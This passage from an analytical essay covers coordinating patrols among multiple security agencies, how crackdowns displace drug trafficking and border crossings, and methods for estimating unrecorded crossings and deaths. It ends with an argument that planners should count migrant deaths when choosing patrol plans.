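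Suppose ten stations each have their own police force, a robbery costs 20 and a full-time patrol costs 10. The ten forces together spend 100 to prevent one robbery, while a single authority could accept the robbery and lose only 20. In general, if a robbery costs *v*, a patrol costs *c*, and *v* is between *c* and *nc*, then *n* defenders lose *nc*/*v* times as much as they need to. The waste grows with the number of defenders here, but Lou and colleagues show that it usually has a limit when the payoffs are more general. The example also depends on there being only one robber, who always attacks.

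Agencies can also use displacement deliberately. In *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) model defenders who can each patrol any target but disagree about which targets matter. In one proof, some defenders prefer a successful attack on some targets to a failed attack on others, so they withdraw patrols from the targets they care less about to draw the attacker there. Two countries that share a migration route could have a similar conflict if each preferred people to cross the other's territory. The paper shows that a fully stable set of patrol plans may not exist, although there is always one that no defender can improve on by more than a tiny amount.

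Agencies can cover a place more of the time by coordinating their patrols. If two agencies each watch it half the time at random, somebody is there 75 percent of the time, but if they take turns, somebody is always there. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) look for a rule to turn the agencies' stated priorities into a joint plan. They prove that with three or more targets, no rule can both guarantee every agency at least its worst result from acting alone and remove every incentive to lie about its priorities. They say their model covers border patrols by different countries, among other cases.

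Counting harm in deaths could make the problem easier than the proof implies. An agency's incentive to lie matters because only the agency knows its own priorities. If a common authority set the weight on a death and used public estimates of the risk, no agency could gain by misreporting that part of its payoffs, though agencies could still exaggerate the other parts.

A common authority could also compensate separate defenders for some of their losses. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) describes how this lets each defender concentrate on certain targets and waste less effort on overlapping patrols.

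*Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* uses payments to reduce overlap, and a charge could discourage displacement in the same way. In the earlier example of two railway stations, a patrol left its own force 10 better off and the other force an average of 16 worse off. If the first force had to pay that 16, it would lose 6 by sending the patrol, so it would not send it. To set the charge, the authority would need to know what share of displaced robbers go to the other station, which is 80 percent in this example.

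### Forecasting where traffic will go

Two studies of drug trafficking suggest that planners can predict where displaced traffic will go, but not how much trafficking will stop. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied crackdowns that followed the election of mayors from the PAN, the party that led Mexico's campaign against traffickers. Governments usually crack down where they already expect trouble, so Dell used very close elections, in which chance largely decided whether a PAN mayor took office.

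Dell then built a map of Mexico's roads and assumed that traffickers take the shortest route from where drugs are produced to the US border. The model closed each municipality where a PAN candidate narrowly won and calculated new routes. Dell checked the new routes against confidential records of drug seizures, which the simplest version of the model did not use.

When a municipality gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by about 18 percent, and the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. Cocaine seizures, which mostly involve different routes, did not rise, which suggests that police were not simply searching harder. Dell also repeated the exercise 1,000 times with randomly chosen crackdowns, and the real estimate was more than three standard deviations above the average of the random ones. However, when Dell extended the period to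 include elections up to 2010, the rise in the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant.

A simpler test of only the municipalities bordering a crackdown found no significant change in seizures or violence. Traffic had moved along the road network, often to places further away, so an evaluator who checked only the area around each crackdown would have missed the displacement.

However, counting only displaced harm would have missed most of the extra violence, which occurred where the crackdowns were. Municipalities that narrowly elected a PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 people a year than those where the PAN narrowly lost, probably because rival groups tried to take over from weakened ones. Dell roughly estimates that this direct effect was 30 times as large as the effect on other municipalities.

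Dell could not estimate the diversion share, because nobody knew how many drugs travelled each route or what fraction the police seized. The paper also uses the model to allocate police to maximise traffickers' costs. Tripling the cost of using 25 well-chosen stretches of road raises traffickers' costs by 17 percent. On 15 percent of stretches, making travel harder would lower their total costs by spreading out congested traffic. The exercise does not count killings along the new routes, although the paper estimates them. Dell treats it as an illustration and doubts whether the crackdowns were desirable.

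*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates cocaine shipments through Central America from the early 2000s to 2014. Each month, two trafficking organisations choose which local groups to use, and those groups decide where to send their shipments. One enforcement agency patrols the routes where it expects to seize the most. After a seizure, traffickers raise their estimate of the risk on that route and may spread out to new ones.

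The simulation reproduced the southward shift in trafficking from Guatemala and Honduras. In seven of the eight areas tested, its shipment volumes were often within a quartile of those in a US government database. A version without the large organisations was much less accurate, which supports the idea that organised opponents are better at finding new routes.

This is a less demanding test than Dell's because the researchers used the same database to set up the model and to check it. The database also records only shipments that the authorities know about. Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction is why trafficking is so widespread. The simulation supports this as an explanation of where traffickers go. It can't show whether interdiction reduces the amount they ship, because the researchers set the total entering the region in advance and, as in the Klíma models, traffickers can't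 give up.

### Measuring the people and deaths that records miss

To find the diversion share, an agency needs to know how many people cross unseen. One method estimates this from repeat arrests. Suppose agents return 1,000 people across the border and catch 400 of them on their next attempt. If all 1,000 tried again, the chance of being caught is 40 percent. An agency with 10,000 arrests would then estimate that people made 25,000 attempts and 15,000 succeeded.

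But if 200 of the 1,000 gave up, the 400 arrests came from only 800 attempts. The chance of being caught is then 50 percent, and only 10,000 attempts succeeded. An agency that ignores deterrence will overestimate how many people get through. Interviews in the towns where people wait to cross could help show how many give up. Cameras at randomly chosen places would be a separate check, as long as the agency didn't use them to direct patrols.

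A similar method can estimate deaths that nobody has recorded. Suppose a medical examiner lists 60 bodies and a volunteer group lists 50, with 30 on both lists. The examiner has recorded 60 percent of the volunteers' cases. If the examiner also recorded 60 percent of all deaths, there were 100 deaths, and the two lists together include 80 of them. The estimate will be too low if both groups search near roads and miss the same remote places. It is also safer for someone other than the patrol agency to keep the count, since a rising total would reflect badly on the agency.

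Experiments could then show how patrols affect total harm. In its 2012 border study, RAND proposed randomised trials that interleave different patrol strategies. Crossers respond to the probability of a patrol at each place, so to measure displacement, the agency would have to vary those probabilities at random and keep each set in place long enough for smugglers to notice. Sending patrols to random places each day would not be enough, because the probabilities could stay the same.

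It would also have to count results across every route at once. Comparing a patrolled zone with its neighbour would count each displaced person twice, as in the Bogotá example. The agency could instead switch the whole region between two plans, but deaths are rare enough to make this slow. If a region has ten deaths a month under one plan and eight under the other, the agency would need about 35 months of each plan for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, even if chance variation is as small as it can reasonably be. It could learn faster by measuring how many people use each route and multiplying by the estimated risk there, but this would miss any change in that risk.

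### Whether planners should count these deaths

If two plans prevent the same number of crossings and one leads to fewer deaths, the fact that the crossers chose the risk is no reason to prefer the deadlier plan. A man who walks into a desert to avoid the police has made his own decision, and a smuggler who lied to him about the distance may deserve more of the blame than the patrol does. But blame can be shared, and the planner controls only the patrols.

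The argument from choice is weaker still for children and bystanders. It is strongest for people like the traffickers in Dell's study, where more than 85 percent of drug-related violence was traffickers killing each other. A planner could give traffickers' deaths less weight than bystanders' deaths, but should have to state that weight openly. Excluding traffickers' deaths would leave most of the killings out of the count.

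Counting deaths could reward dangerous behaviour, because more people may attempt the journey if patrols make it safer. A harm term with an outside option already includes this effect, since each additional crosser adds to expected deaths. In the first table, moving the whole patrol to the desert raises crossings from 670 to 965 but lowers expected deaths from 0.70 to 0.14.

Smugglers might also send people into the desert on purpose to draw patrols away from the city. A large smuggling group might be able to change the plan this way, though a single crosser can't. The planner can make this tactic less rewarding by committing to a plan in advance, as in a Stackelberg game, instead of moving patrols after every death. Some risk remains whenever the planner updates the plan from recent records.

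Leaving deaths out of the objective has the same effect as estimating the risk at zero, which is usually a worse guess than even a poor estimate. Suppose the planner in the first table uses a weight of 500 and the true desert risk is 1 in 500. If the planner thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000, the resulting plan is worse than the best one by the equivalent of 20 crossings. The loss is 29 if the planner thinks the risk is 1 in 250, and 111 if the planner ignores deaths. Estimates of danger are poor, but the experts who set ARMOR's payoffs had even less evidence.

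The hardest question is who has the authority to decide. A police commander may have a legal duty to enforce the border and no power to let more people cross in order to save foreigners' lives. That is a good reason for a legislature or minister to set the weight given to deaths or the ceiling on them. The agency should still include deaths in its forecast, since it can estimate and publish the expected deaths under each plan without changing its patrols.

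Some agencies already have part of the authority they would need. The aims of Chile's border decree include protecting people's physical safety, and the US Border Patrol runs a programme to reduce migrant deaths. Those aims are enough to justify choosing the plan with the fewest expected deaths when several plans would reduce crossings by about the same amount. The agency needs someone else to decide how many crossings are acceptable only when saving lives means allowing many more of them.
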